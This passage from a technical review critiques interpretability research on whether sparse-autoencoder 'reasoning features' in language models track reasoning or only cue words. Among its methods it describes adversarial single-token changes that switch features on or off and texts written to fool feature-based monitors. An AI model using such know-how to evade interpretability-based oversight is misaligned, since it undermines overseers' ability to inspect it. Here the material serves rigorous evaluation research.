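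Ma and colleagues' model helps explain why averaging would matter. In an average over 64 tokens, a component present at every token keeps its full size, a cue that affects only one token shrinks to a 64th, and variation that is independent from token to token shrinks to about an eighth. Averaging therefore favours whatever persists through the passage, and the 66% figure suggests that something related to backtracking persists. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs fail because they must reconstruct every token, so details of wording and formatting compete with meaning for a limited number of active features. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE.

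The experiment covers one model and one fairly well-defined kind of reasoning, and a detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. But all the SAEs were allowed the same number of active features, so sparsity alone can't explain such a large difference. The preference for cues may depend as much on the unit of text an SAE has to reconstruct as on sparsity.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also damage a feature for a concept that does have a stable direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE can achieve the same reconstruction with only the "short" feature active, by adding the "starts with S" direction to it. The general "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

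Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. With a separate feature for each direction, two features are active and their values add up to 2. With a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions, only one feature is active, and its value is √2, or about 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features therefore favour absorption.

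Chanin and colleagues first produced feature absorption in a small artificial example with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only with another, the SAE's feature for the broader one stopped responding if both were present. The researchers then found the same pattern in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. A feature that was active on most tokens starting with S was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature had only a small component in the "starts with S" direction, but it was active about five times as strongly as the general feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

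*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as the failure of the broad feature on part of the narrow concept. It distinguishes this from feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary jointly cover what one broad feature covered in a smaller one. Unlike splitting, absorption leaves the broad feature with exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Absorption can also be partial, and *SAEBench* (2025) adds measures for this and for cases that several features share.

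In the sparsity theorem, reasoning has no feature because it has no direction of its own. With absorption, a reasoning feature could exist and still miss whole categories of reasoning. Suppose a more specific feature for proof by contradiction has absorbed those proofs. If a researcher rewrote a solution as a proof by contradiction, the reasoning feature would stop firing, and the researcher might conclude that it had been tracking the old wording. To rule out absorption, the researcher would have to look for another feature that fires in its place and check whether that feature carries the reasoning direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

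## Injecting cue words into text that lacks the concept

If a candidate feature responds to the wording of reasoning and not to the reasoning itself, the same words should activate it in a recipe or a news report. Ma and colleagues tested this with token injection, inserting the tokens on which a feature was most active into ordinary web text and measuring how much its activation rose. The texts with and without the inserted tokens differ by only a few words, unlike the texts compared in contrastive selection, so any rise must come from those words or from how they disrupt the surrounding text.

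### The procedure

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues averaged its activation on every distinct token in the reasoning dataset and ranked the tokens. They ranked pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens (bigrams and trigrams) the same way. A token had to occur at least five times to be ranked, a bigram three times and a trigram twice, which excluded some that would have ranked high by chance.

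They then compared 500 unaltered web texts with 500 into which they had inserted some of these tokens, using eight strategies. Every text was 64 tokens long. Four strategies used three tokens from the top ten, placed at the start of the text, scattered through it, substituted for randomly chosen words, or joined with commas. Two used a pair of bigrams from the top 20, and two used a single trigram from the top ten. Some strategies kept a token with the words that usually precede it, so that it appeared in something like its normal context.

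As before, a text's score was the feature's highest activation on any token. For each strategy, they calculated Cohen's d between the scores of the injected and baseline texts, and the largest of the eight values determined the feature's class. The last column of the table converts d into a probability, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Class | Largest d | How often a random injected text outscores a random baseline text |
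|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | below 56% |

Other researchers take a feature's top tokens as evidence for its label. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which compares two reasoning modes of a model, sorts the top tokens of 20 features into groups such as logical connectives, and interprets one feature as a proxy for exploratory reasoning and self-correction. But a feature that detected only the words would have the same top tokens. Injection tests for this by adding those tokens to text that lacks the concept and checking whether the feature activates, which would count against the label.

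### How many candidates respond

In the final version of their study, Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to injection in the main configurations. The first version gave a range of 59% to 94%. Both ranges count every feature with a d of at least 0.2, and at that level an injected text outscores a baseline text only slightly more than half the time. Between 23% and 66% reached 0.8. In their summary for lay readers, Ma and colleagues write that shallow cues can explain most candidates. This is a stronger claim than saying that most candidates respond to cues, and the features that respond only weakly do little to support it.

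How candidates are ranked hardly affects the count. For one layer of Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by ROC-AUC and by how much more often they were active on reasoning text. Of the top 100 features, 95 responded under the first ranking and 96 under the second.

The choice of model matters much more. The next table gives results for three models outside the main experiments. "Natural d" is the average difference between reasoning text and web text for the same candidates, and "injected d" is the average of each candidate's best result.

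| Model and dataset | Natural d | Injected d | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, s1K | 0.851 | 0.909 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Inquiry | 1.015 | 0.613 | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, s1K | 0.709 | 0.285 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B, General Inquiry | 0.764 | 0.294 | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B, s1K | 0.636 | 0.281 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
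| Gemma-2-2B, General Inquiry | 0.602 | 0.207 | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In the two Gemma-2 models, the injected d is only 34% to 44% of the natural one, and at most 8% of the candidates are token-driven. It is unclear why. Dictionary size and activation function don't explain the difference, because the Gemma-3 dictionaries have the same number of features and also use JumpReLU. Ma and colleagues conclude that these candidates rely less on shallow cues, but warn that this doesn't make them genuine reasoning features. They also used counterexamples to test a sample of the features left over after injection.

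### How close injected text comes to real reasoning

Cohen's d doesn't show whether injected web text activates a feature as strongly as real reasoning text does. Ma and colleagues published the activation levels for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, using the best strategy for each feature. The bottom row is calculated from their figures.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
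| Web text | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| Web text with injected tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |
| Share of the gap that injection closes | 94% | 36% | 94% |

Ma and colleagues say that injection brings activations to parity with reasoning text. This is true of the mean, which a few very active features dominate. If the medians are taken across features, as the description suggests, the inserted words closed only about a third of the gap for a typical candidate. This figure is rough because the median feature may differ from row to row. Calculating the share for each feature and then taking the median would be more reliable. The configuration also had one of the weakest responses to injection in the main experiments, with an average d of 0.539, so injection may close more of the gap in other configurations.

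The average injected d across the 14 main configurations was 0.974. In six of them, the average exceeded 1.043, the highest average for real reasoning text in any of the 14. A feature that responds to cues would behave this way, because injection puts a given cue into every text, while only some reasoning traces contain it. The result is much harder to explain if the feature responds mainly to reasoning, since the injected texts contain none.

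Yet a pure word detector should respond far more strongly than these candidates did. If 5% of web texts contain "wait", then inserting it into every text would give a d of about 6 for the invented feature from earlier, which is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. Real activations vary more than this, so no actual feature would come close to 6, but a d of 0.8 is clearly compatible with a feature that depends only partly on the word.

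Another of their measurements casts doubt on d as a measure of how much a feature depends on particular words. Ma and colleagues calculated what share of each feature's total activation fell on its 30 most activating tokens. The average share was higher for the General Inquiry candidates than for the s1K candidates in all seven combinations of model and layer. Since the General Inquiry candidates depended more on a few tokens, one would expect injection to affect them more, but it affected them less in six of the seven combinations.

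This is probably because General Inquiry cues such as "I", "need" and "first" are common on web pages, so many baseline texts already contained them and adding more made little difference. Competition mathematics vocabulary is rarer there. If this explanation is right, d depends partly on how rare the inserted words are in web text, so a low value doesn't show that a feature doesn't respond to wording.

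### The missing control words

Choosing the largest of eight results produces few false positives by chance. With 500 texts in each group, d has a standard error of about √(2/500), or 0.063. If injection had no effect and the eight results were independent, the largest would average about 0.09 and would exceed 0.2 for about 0.6% of features. Under this rule, however, "token-driven" means only that at least one way of inserting the tokens has a large effect.

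The choice of tokens is a more serious problem. Ma and colleagues chose tokens on which the feature is active, and they score a text by its highest activation on any token. An inserted token can therefore raise the whole text's score just by activating the feature at its own position. Almost any feature that responds consistently to certain words will pass.

If researchers inserted the Golden Gate Bridge's name into 500 web pages, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would surely also become active on nearly all of them. This would not show that the label was wrong, because the pages would now mention the bridge. Injection can count against a label only if the inserted words can occur without the concept. The word "therefore" can, but this is less clear for a trigram copied from a calculation.

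Interpreting these numbers would be easier with data on how the same features respond to other inserted words. All eight strategies use top-activating tokens, and Ma and colleagues report no control with random tokens. Three stray tokens in the middle of a sentence make it ungrammatical, so a feature for garbled text would respond whichever tokens were inserted. This disruption is unlikely to produce a d of 0.8 in so many features, but it could well explain some of the results between 0.2 and 0.5.

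A comparison with other features is also missing. Researchers could take 100 features that nobody has linked to reasoning, insert each feature's top tokens into web text, and count how many features respond. If 80% did, a similar figure for the reasoning candidates would not distinguish them from SAE features in general.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) shows how such controls can work in a related experiment. The researchers improved a base model's solutions by replacing some of its tokens with those of a stronger reasoning model where the two disagreed most. To test whether any tokens from the stronger model would have helped, or any change near the beginning, they replaced tokens at random positions in one control and only the first tokens in another. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, at the points of disagreement, worked better than replacing 25%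 in either control. Token injection needs the same two controls, one for the effect of inserting words at all and one for the effect of where they are inserted.

### Where the words go

In the configuration with the published activation levels, putting the tokens at the start of the text gave the largest d for 69.7% of the features. Activations at the start can be atypical, since a token there has almost no text before it and many models treat the opening position differently. Baseline texts have an opening position too, so position alone can't produce a difference, but a combination of position and word could.

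A simpler explanation may be that the altered text looks like the opening of a trace. If Ma and colleagues kept the first 64 tokens of each trace, many of the top tokens come from phrases that begin traces, such as "Okay, so I need to". Inserting those tokens at the start of a web page puts them in their usual position.

Ma and colleagues interpret the success of this strategy as a sign that the mere presence of the tokens is usually enough, but it could equally be a sign that context matters. A feature that responded only to the words would be about as active wherever they appeared, so scattering three tokens through a text should win about as often as putting them at the start. However, the percentage of wins doesn't show the margins, and the other strategies may have done almost as well. The objection about context would be much weaker if most candidates still reached the same class with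 the start position excluded.

### A cue as evidence of reasoning

Even a good detector of reasoning might respond to an injected cue. The models in these experiments read from left to right, so when "wait" appears they can't see what follows. In the earlier example, 70% of reasoning texts and 5% of web texts contained the word. Suppose 5% of all texts contain reasoning. On reading "wait", an ideal reader should raise the probability of reasoning from 5% to 42%. A feature that tracked this probability would rise sharply at the word and fall once the text turned out to be about voicemail. Only the peak would count towards the text's score, so the feature might well be classified as token-driven.

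Ma and colleagues would not accept such a feature as genuine, because their definition rules out responses to cues alone. That requirement is sensible for a monitor that raises an alarm at every peak, but it is too strict for deciding what the feature represents, because it requires certainty before the text provides it.

Researchers could distinguish a feature that uses context from one that only detects the word by inserting the cue later in a text. "Wait" is much weaker evidence of reasoning after 50 tokens of a bread recipe than at the start of a text, so a feature that uses context should respond less to it in the recipe, while a feature for the word should respond just as strongly. The good results from inserting the cue at the start are what we would expect if the feature uses context, but the explanations based on position fit them equally well.

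### A better-controlled test

An improved experiment would start with control words. For each cue, researchers would choose another word that is about as common in web text and belongs to the same part of speech, but on which the feature is not especially active. They would insert it in the same places and subtract its effect. They would then report the rest as a share of the gap between web text and reasoning text:

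share = (activation with cue − activation with control word) / (activation on reasoning text − activation on web text)

Suppose a feature's average activation is 2 on web text, 3 when a control word is injected into that text, 6 when a cue word is injected, and 10 on reasoning text. The cue accounts for (6 − 3) / (10 − 2), or 37.5%, of the gap between web text and reasoning text. If the standard deviation within each group is 2, Cohen's d for cue injection is (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. Ma and colleagues would class this feature as token-driven by a wide margin, although most of its response to reasoning text comes from something else.

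Injection shows only whether a cue is sufficient to activate a feature, so researchers should also remove the cues from reasoning text to test whether they are necessary. The table shows why both tests matter. It assumes that every reasoning text and no web text contains the cue, and that the feature is either fully active or inactive.

| The feature is active if the text contains | Gap closed by injecting the cue | Gap lost by removing the cue |
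|---|---|---|
| the cue | 100% | 100% |
| reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| the cue or reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| the cue and reasoning together | 0% | 100% |

Injection alone cannot distinguish a feature that detects only the cue from one that detects reasoning but can also be triggered by the cue. It also cannot distinguish a true reasoning feature from one that needs both the cue and a suitable context. Ma and colleagues would class both features in the second pair as context-dependent.

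Wang and colleagues' backtracking experiment was a removal test, and it showed that their two ordinary SAEs depended on the cue words in nearly all the passages. A removal test also needs a control in which researchers delete the same number of other words. It can miss a dependence on cues if researchers delete every "wait" but leave a "hmm" in the trace.

Researchers can change one property at a time more cleanly in images than in text. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 with human-annotated concepts. They then changed specific attributes and checked whether the matching features changed accordingly. The agreement sometimes got worse with larger dictionaries. The method depends on human annotations of which attributes are present, and reasoning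 datasets rarely have comparable annotations for individual passages.

### Adversarial changes to the input

Words unrelated to a feature's concept can still change the feature's activation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*), Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes that alter which features are active. Their method uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. They applied it to short texts, mostly 10 to 20 tokens long, in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models. They appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end of this prompt, so the changed token had to affect features at a later position.

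In Li and colleagues' main example, which used Gemma-2-9B and a set of harmful instructions, only 20% to 30% of the most active features were still among the most active after a single change. Li and colleagues also tried to switch selected features on or off, and succeeded for over 60% of them overall and about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that had been least active on a text, probably because many of these are dead, meaning no input activates them.

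Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own representation had changed by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly, to detect broad concepts such as harmfulness or positive sentiment. The probes missed the concept more often on the altered texts than on the originals, but by at most 4.5 percentage points and usually less. Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE's description of the text is fragile even where the underlying model is stable.

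The comparison favours the probes in two ways. The search targeted the features, and a search targeting the probes might have made them fail too. The probes also detected the general topic or tone of a dataset, while many of the features presumably stood for something narrower. Replacing one word in a 15-word sentence can change a narrow concept without changing the general topic, in which case the feature should switch off. A fairer experiment would use a feature and a probe for the same concept and attack both equally hard.

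Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the selected features switched on or off. So the set of most active features changes somewhat even without an adversary, but switching a particular feature on or off took a deliberate search.

One possible explanation is interference between overlapping feature directions, since an attacker could combine many small overlaps into a large effect. If attacks exploit interference, adversarial images should activate more features than clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this in ResNet18, an image classifier. In the network's fourth main layer, images altered in many small steps activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but images from a simpler attack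 activated only 1.02 times as many. Interference may therefore matter for some attacks but not others.

An SAE can also make attacks less effective. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes designed for the original model worked less often when an SAE was inserted into it, so that later layers received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The fewer features the SAE could use at once, the less often the suffixes worked. A sparse reconstruction apparently discards some of what these attacks rely on. Greater resistance to these suffixes doesn't make the individual features more trustworthy.

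A search through the whole vocabulary can find a triggering token for a large share of features, including well-labelled ones, so the existence of such a token is weak evidence against a label. The tokens in the experiments by Ma and colleagues are more informative because they came from the reasoning traces that researchers had used to pick the features. A feature that responds to those tokens will have looked like a reasoning feature in the original comparison, whether or not it detects reasoning.

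## Counterexamples and paraphrases

Token injection can miss a feature that responds to a whole phrase. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B seems to respond to the word "I" in "First, I need to". A few stray tokens rarely form that phrase, so the injection test classed the feature as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues tested such features again with LLM-guided falsification, in which a language model writes whole passages meant to show that a feature doesn't track reasoning.

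### How the search works

The language model is Gemini 3 Pro, and the search runs in rounds:

1. Gemini receives the feature's most activating tokens and phrases, along with a few reasoning texts that activate it strongly and the activation at each token. It proposes a hypothesis about what the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts, avoiding the suspected pattern.
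3. The researchers run all ten texts through the model under study and apply the cut-offs given earlier: above half of the feature's maximum for a false positive, and below 5% of it for a false negative.
4. The search stops once it has at least three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.
5. Gemini reviews the results, describes what the feature detects, and classifies it as a genuine reasoning feature or as a confound, meaning a pattern that merely accompanies reasoning. It also states how confident it is.

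Where a configuration had more than 20 context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues tested a random 20. They tested 248 features across the 14 main configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. In the three additional models, it classified all 117 tested features as confounds, 100 of them with high confidence.

An appendix on the speed of the search puts the total number of context-dependent features from the main experiments at 153, without explaining why this differs from the total given elsewhere. The first version of the study gave a third total, 196. All the verdicts were negative, so the discrepancy doesn't change the main result, but the speed figures may cover only about 60% of the features.

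The meaning of "high confidence" is also unclear. The first version defined it as finding counterexamples consistently over several rounds. Yet the search ended after one round for 47 of the 153 features, and only 12 features lacked a high-confidence rating, so at least 35 received that rating after a single round.

### Feature 1123 and its counterexamples

Ma and colleagues print the openings of the counterexamples for 20 features in one layer of Gemma-3-4B. One of these features, 1123, is strongly active on a text about a girl called Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The writer concludes that "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". The feature is also strongly active on a text whose writer tries to answer a question about AI research by thinking about which areas have attracted the most attention lately.

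In Gemini's interpretation, the feature detects a first-person template that combines "I" with sequence words, such as "first" and "next", and adverbs, such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". The three false positives follow this template closely. In one, somebody has "comprehensively filtered the water supply" of a colony and then inspected the storage tanks. The others are about tidying server racks and stocking a break room with coffee.

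These texts are fairly convincing examples of text without reasoning, because they report finished chores and the printed parts don't weigh up alternatives or work anything out. They are also very odd, since few people would write that they had comprehensively organised some server racks, and Gemini has packed several of the suspected cues into every sentence. The texts show that heavy use of the template can activate the feature without reasoning, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary writing does so.

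The false negatives are more mixed. The paraphrase of the sticker problem keeps the numbers and the subtraction, but no longer spells out the step from "gives away" to "subtract". A second false negative, which seems to correspond to the text about AI research, states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The original writer was looking for an answer, but the paraphrase contains only the answer, so a feature that tracked the search should not activate on it.

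### False positives that contain planning

Ma and colleagues count "deliberative planning" as reasoning, which makes some of their false positives questionable. The false positives for feature 163 are texts about how to reach a ruined temple, how to cross a mountain pass and how a company should enforce its privacy policy. Each one gives a goal and the steps for achieving it. Gemini's explanation describes the feature as responding to "goal-oriented sequencing" but treats this as evidence against a reasoning feature, because the feature doesn't distinguish planning in thought from instructions for physical action. But a feature for planning in general wouldn't have to make that distinction.

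The label "non-reasoning" is harder to justify for one of feature 14872's false positives, in which the writer needs to find out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes. Picking the evidence that would answer a question is a small piece of reasoning. It isn't obviously smaller than dividing 4 bananas between 2 friends, which happens in one of the reasoning texts that activate the same feature.

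For feature 6048, the reasoning texts and the false positives are almost interchangeable. In one reasoning text, the writer starts to answer a question about databases, notes the need to outline some strategies and first considers indexing. In one false positive, the writer does the same with a question about sourdough, noting the need to identify the processes of fermentation and first considering the yeast. The first text counts as reasoning because it comes from General Inquiry CoT, and the second counts as non-reasoning because Gemini wrote it as a non-reasoning example. If the first contains reasoning, so does the second. If neither does, the feature responds to the preamble of an answer, and part of the problem is the reasoning dataset, which consists of such preambles once its texts are cut to 64 tokens.

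Of the 20 features, at least eight have false positives that set out a goal and steps towards it. For four others, the false positives are descriptions without a plan, for example of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle. Whether the false positives of the remaining features contain reasoning depends on how broadly one defines reasoning. "First, I need to wipe the table" is a plan of sorts, but according to Gemini's interpretation, feature 4010 had an activation of about 677 both on sentences like this one and on the planning of a calculation. It is hard to see why a reasoning feature would activate equally on both, so the equal activation is better evidence against a reasoning feature than the label "non-reasoning" is.

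### Paraphrases that drop steps

Some paraphrases summarise the reasoning. For feature 491, one original text is about where ethical problems can arise in AI development, starting with the training data. The corresponding false negative is a single sentence saying that the risks are greatest during data collection.

Even a small change in a paraphrase can remove the concept a feature tracks. In a text that activates feature 14872, the writer divides 17 candies by 2, gets 8.5, notices that nobody can hand out half a candy, and switches to whole numbers. The paraphrase says from the start that the candies must stay whole and arrives at 8 with 1 left over. The problem and the constraint are the same, but the writer no longer notices and corrects a mistake. If the feature tracked self-correction, its failure to activate on this paraphrase would not be a false negative.

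The strongest example in the appendix is feature 444, which seems to respond to abstract nouns such as "process", "topic" and "sentence". In one false positive, an editor circles a sentence in red and complains about the structure of a paragraph. In one false negative, the writer subtracts 27 from 100, explains that the zeros make it necessary to borrow, and moves on to the neighbouring columns. This paraphrase is in the first person, gives reasons and includes at least as much of the calculation as the original excerpt, but the feature stayed below 5% of its maximum. Ma and colleagues labelled both texts correctly, and together the texts make it very unlikely that the feature tracks reasoning.

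Even here, two of the three false negatives are nearly the same text, with "subtract 27 from 100" in one and "take 27 away from 100" in the other. The same is true of feature 1148, so three counterexamples are not always three independent failures.

Researchers could check the paraphrases by asking readers who don't know the feature's activation on either text to list the steps in the original and in the paraphrase, then keeping only the pairs whose lists match. This check is possible in the final version of the study but not in the first, where a false negative could be any reasoning text that avoided the suspected pattern, so there was no original to compare it with.

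### What three counterexamples can refute

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a feature is active on all reasoning and on nothing else. Hardly any useful detector meets that standard, and a search that allows 50 attempts at false positives and 50 at false negatives will find counterexamples to most of those that don't. The table gives the probability that the search finds three of each, assuming each of Gemini's texts has the same, independent chance of being a valid counterexample.

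| Chance that a single text succeeds | Three of each within two rounds | Three of each within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 79% |
| 20% | 10% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 69% | almost 100% |

A feature that responded correctly to 90% of these deliberately difficult texts would still fail the test four times out of five. If "not genuine" meant only that the search had found a counterexample, a feature with that label could still be a rather good detector.

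The speed of the search is much stronger evidence against the candidates. In the appendix, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, and only 3 of the 153 reached the tenth. A feature with a 10% error rate would almost never fail that fast. The row for 40% comes closest to the reported figures, and the 31% of searches that ended after one round suggest a success rate slightly above one half. These are rough averages, because features differ and Gemini can learn from earlier rounds. Still, if the texts are correctly labelled, the features misclassified roughly half of what Gemini wrote. Ma and colleagues could have reported this rate directly, but they didn't.

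A feature can have a high error rate on texts written to fool it and a low one elsewhere. Suppose such texts make up 1 in 1,000 of the non-reasoning texts a monitor reads, and the feature is wrong on 40% of these and 2% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate is then 2.04%. The texts written to fool it barely raise this rate in ordinary use, but 40% is the relevant figure when someone is trying to set off the alarm. An error rate is therefore informative only alongside a description of the texts used to measure it. The audit of GPT-2 XL neurons by Huang, Geiger and colleagues provided both, taking its test sentences from the wording of each label and reporting the proportion of failures.

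### No positive control and no blinded judge

Ma and colleagues found no genuine features among 248 candidates, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often their test detects a genuine feature. If it always does, the result implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.2% of such candidates are genuine. If it detects only one in ten, the limit is about 12%, and if it never detects any, the result implies nothing. Researchers need a positive control, a feature already known to track its concept, to find out which case applies, and Ma and colleagues don't report one.

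A feature for Arabic script would probably pass, because Gemini couldn't write Arabic without Arabic letters or easily find other text that activates the feature. But this would show only that the test works for concepts with sharp boundaries. For reasoning, human ratings would make a better control. Researchers could ask people to rate from 0 to 10 how much reasoning a passage contains, and use the average rating in place of the feature's activation. Gemini would then try to find "non-reasoning" texts with a rating above 5 and "reasoning" paraphrases with a rating below 0.5. If the passage about the bookshelf got a 6, it would count as an error by the human raters, and researchers would know that the test is too strict.

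A related weakness is that Gemini writes the texts, decides which contain reasoning and judges the feature. Ma and colleagues say they reviewed all the counterexamples by hand, which is some protection, but they don't report how many they rejected or whether the reviewers knew the activations and the intended label. A reviewer who knew that the bookshelf passage was supposed to be a false positive would probably read it as a description of a chore rather than as reasoning.

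Tian and colleagues avoided this by having human raters check their generated texts. The raters saw 102 passages without being told where each one came from: 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating passages, and 16 texts written for unrelated features. They rated 96% of the real passages as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples or closely related to them, and all 16 texts for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. This showed that they could tell good texts from bad ones. They rated only one of the 62 generated texts "unrelated".

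The paraphrases need a control. Gemini could rewrite the same reasoning texts just as heavily while keeping the suspected pattern. If the feature stayed active on these versions but became inactive on the paraphrases that remove the pattern, the pattern would be responsible for the feature's activation. If both kinds of rewriting made the feature inactive, researchers would learn only that it is inactive on text Gemini has rewritten.

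### Sensitivity across thousands of features

Searching for counterexamples takes many model calls per feature and produces a verdict. Tian and colleagues instead measured a rate, using one call per feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten new ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They left out descriptions of the feature because, in early trials, adding automatic ones made the new passages less likely to activate it. They found that these descriptions were sometimes too general.

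A language model could get high scores for every feature by copying the examples, so Tian and colleagues checked for copying. A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating passage in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of activating passages.

Sensitivity was largely separate from the usual measures of quality. Among the features tested in one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, its correlation with interpretability score was 0.24. Its correlations with how often a feature is active and with how closely its direction resembles another feature's were close to zero. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider in seven SAE designs. The true decline may be steeper than measured, because the filters that favour simple features removed 51% of features in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

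A high score on this measure doesn't support a label such as "reasoning". GPT-4.1-mini imitates whatever the activating passages have in common, including their wording. If a feature responds only to "wait", all 15 examples will contain "wait", the ten new texts will contain it too, and the sensitivity will be close to 100%. The method tests whether a feature responds reliably to texts like its examples. Researchers need paraphrases to find out whether it responds to the concept when the wording differs.

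### When a paraphrase pushes a feature below the cut-off

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature that is active on a text is still active on a paraphrase. They trained Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. As they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised k with it, sensitivity fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features, which are active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. For common features, active at least half the time, it fell only from 99.8% to 95.6%.

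Frequent activation inflates the sensitivity figures for common features. A feature active on a random 90% of texts would have a sensitivity of 90% without tracking anything. A rare feature active at random would have a sensitivity of at most 5%, so 58.5% indicates considerable stability, along with many failures.

To separate the effects of dictionary size and k, Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare features.

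| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept (k = 32, 64, 128) | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from increasing k. Reconstruction error fell as k rose, so choosing an SAE by that error would favor the dictionaries with less reliable rare features. This also complicates the argument that sparsity is to blame for missing concepts, because those dictionaries were less sparse.

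Top-K selection keeps only the k features with the highest scores, so a paraphrase can make a feature inactive while barely changing its score. Suppose that k is 2 and that three features have scores of 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00, so the first two are active. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 4.95, 3.00 and 3.01, the third feature replaces the second, although neither score has changed by more than 0.02. With a larger k, the cut-off falls among lower scores, which are closer together. The gap between the scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected was below 0.01 in 10% of cases at k = 32 and in 54% at k = 128. Features nearest the cut-off became inactive after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%.

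The 0.6% figure matters for the counterexamples of Ma and colleagues. Their false negatives are probably not accidents in which a feature narrowly loses its place among the active features. Their paraphrases start from texts on which the feature is especially strong, and such a feature is normally far above any cut-off. Most of their dictionaries also use JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, so features don't compete for places. The figure comes from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so it may not carry over exactly. Still, if ordinary rewording rarely switches off a strongly active feature, Gemini's repeated success in doing so by avoiding certain phrases suggests that the phrases were important.

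For other features, researchers can check by looking at the score before selection. If the score drops only from 3.02 to 3.00, a competing feature displaced it, but if it drops to 0.1, the paraphrase removed what the feature was responding to.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to add a term to the SAE's training that keeps the features that are active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. It is less certain whether it makes labels more accurate because, as they point out, some rare features may properly encode wording. A feature for the word "wait" should become inactive when a paraphrase removes the word, and training it to stay active would make its label less accurate.

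### False negatives caused by absorption

Feature absorption can also produce false negatives, because a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one has taken over its work.

Absorption should make a feature fail on a particular subject or type of argument regardless of wording, while a cue detector should fail on any subject when the cue is missing. A paraphrase that keeps the type of argument is therefore a better test of cue dependence than a reasoning text on another topic. In the example of feature 444, the original and the paraphrase both involve subtracting 27 from 100, so a specific subtraction feature should have suppressed the general feature in both.

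This doesn't rule out absorption completely. A dictionary might contain a feature for informal arithmetic that is active only on the paraphrase. Ma and colleagues distinguish absorption from their own explanation in theory, but they don't report checking whether another feature was active instead in their false negatives.

If researchers find absorption, they can still use the features as a group. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a feature for algebra absorbs part of a feature for mathematics. A monitor for mathematics could respond to either feature, but the claim about the general feature would have to be narrower, for example "mathematics other than algebra".

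### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

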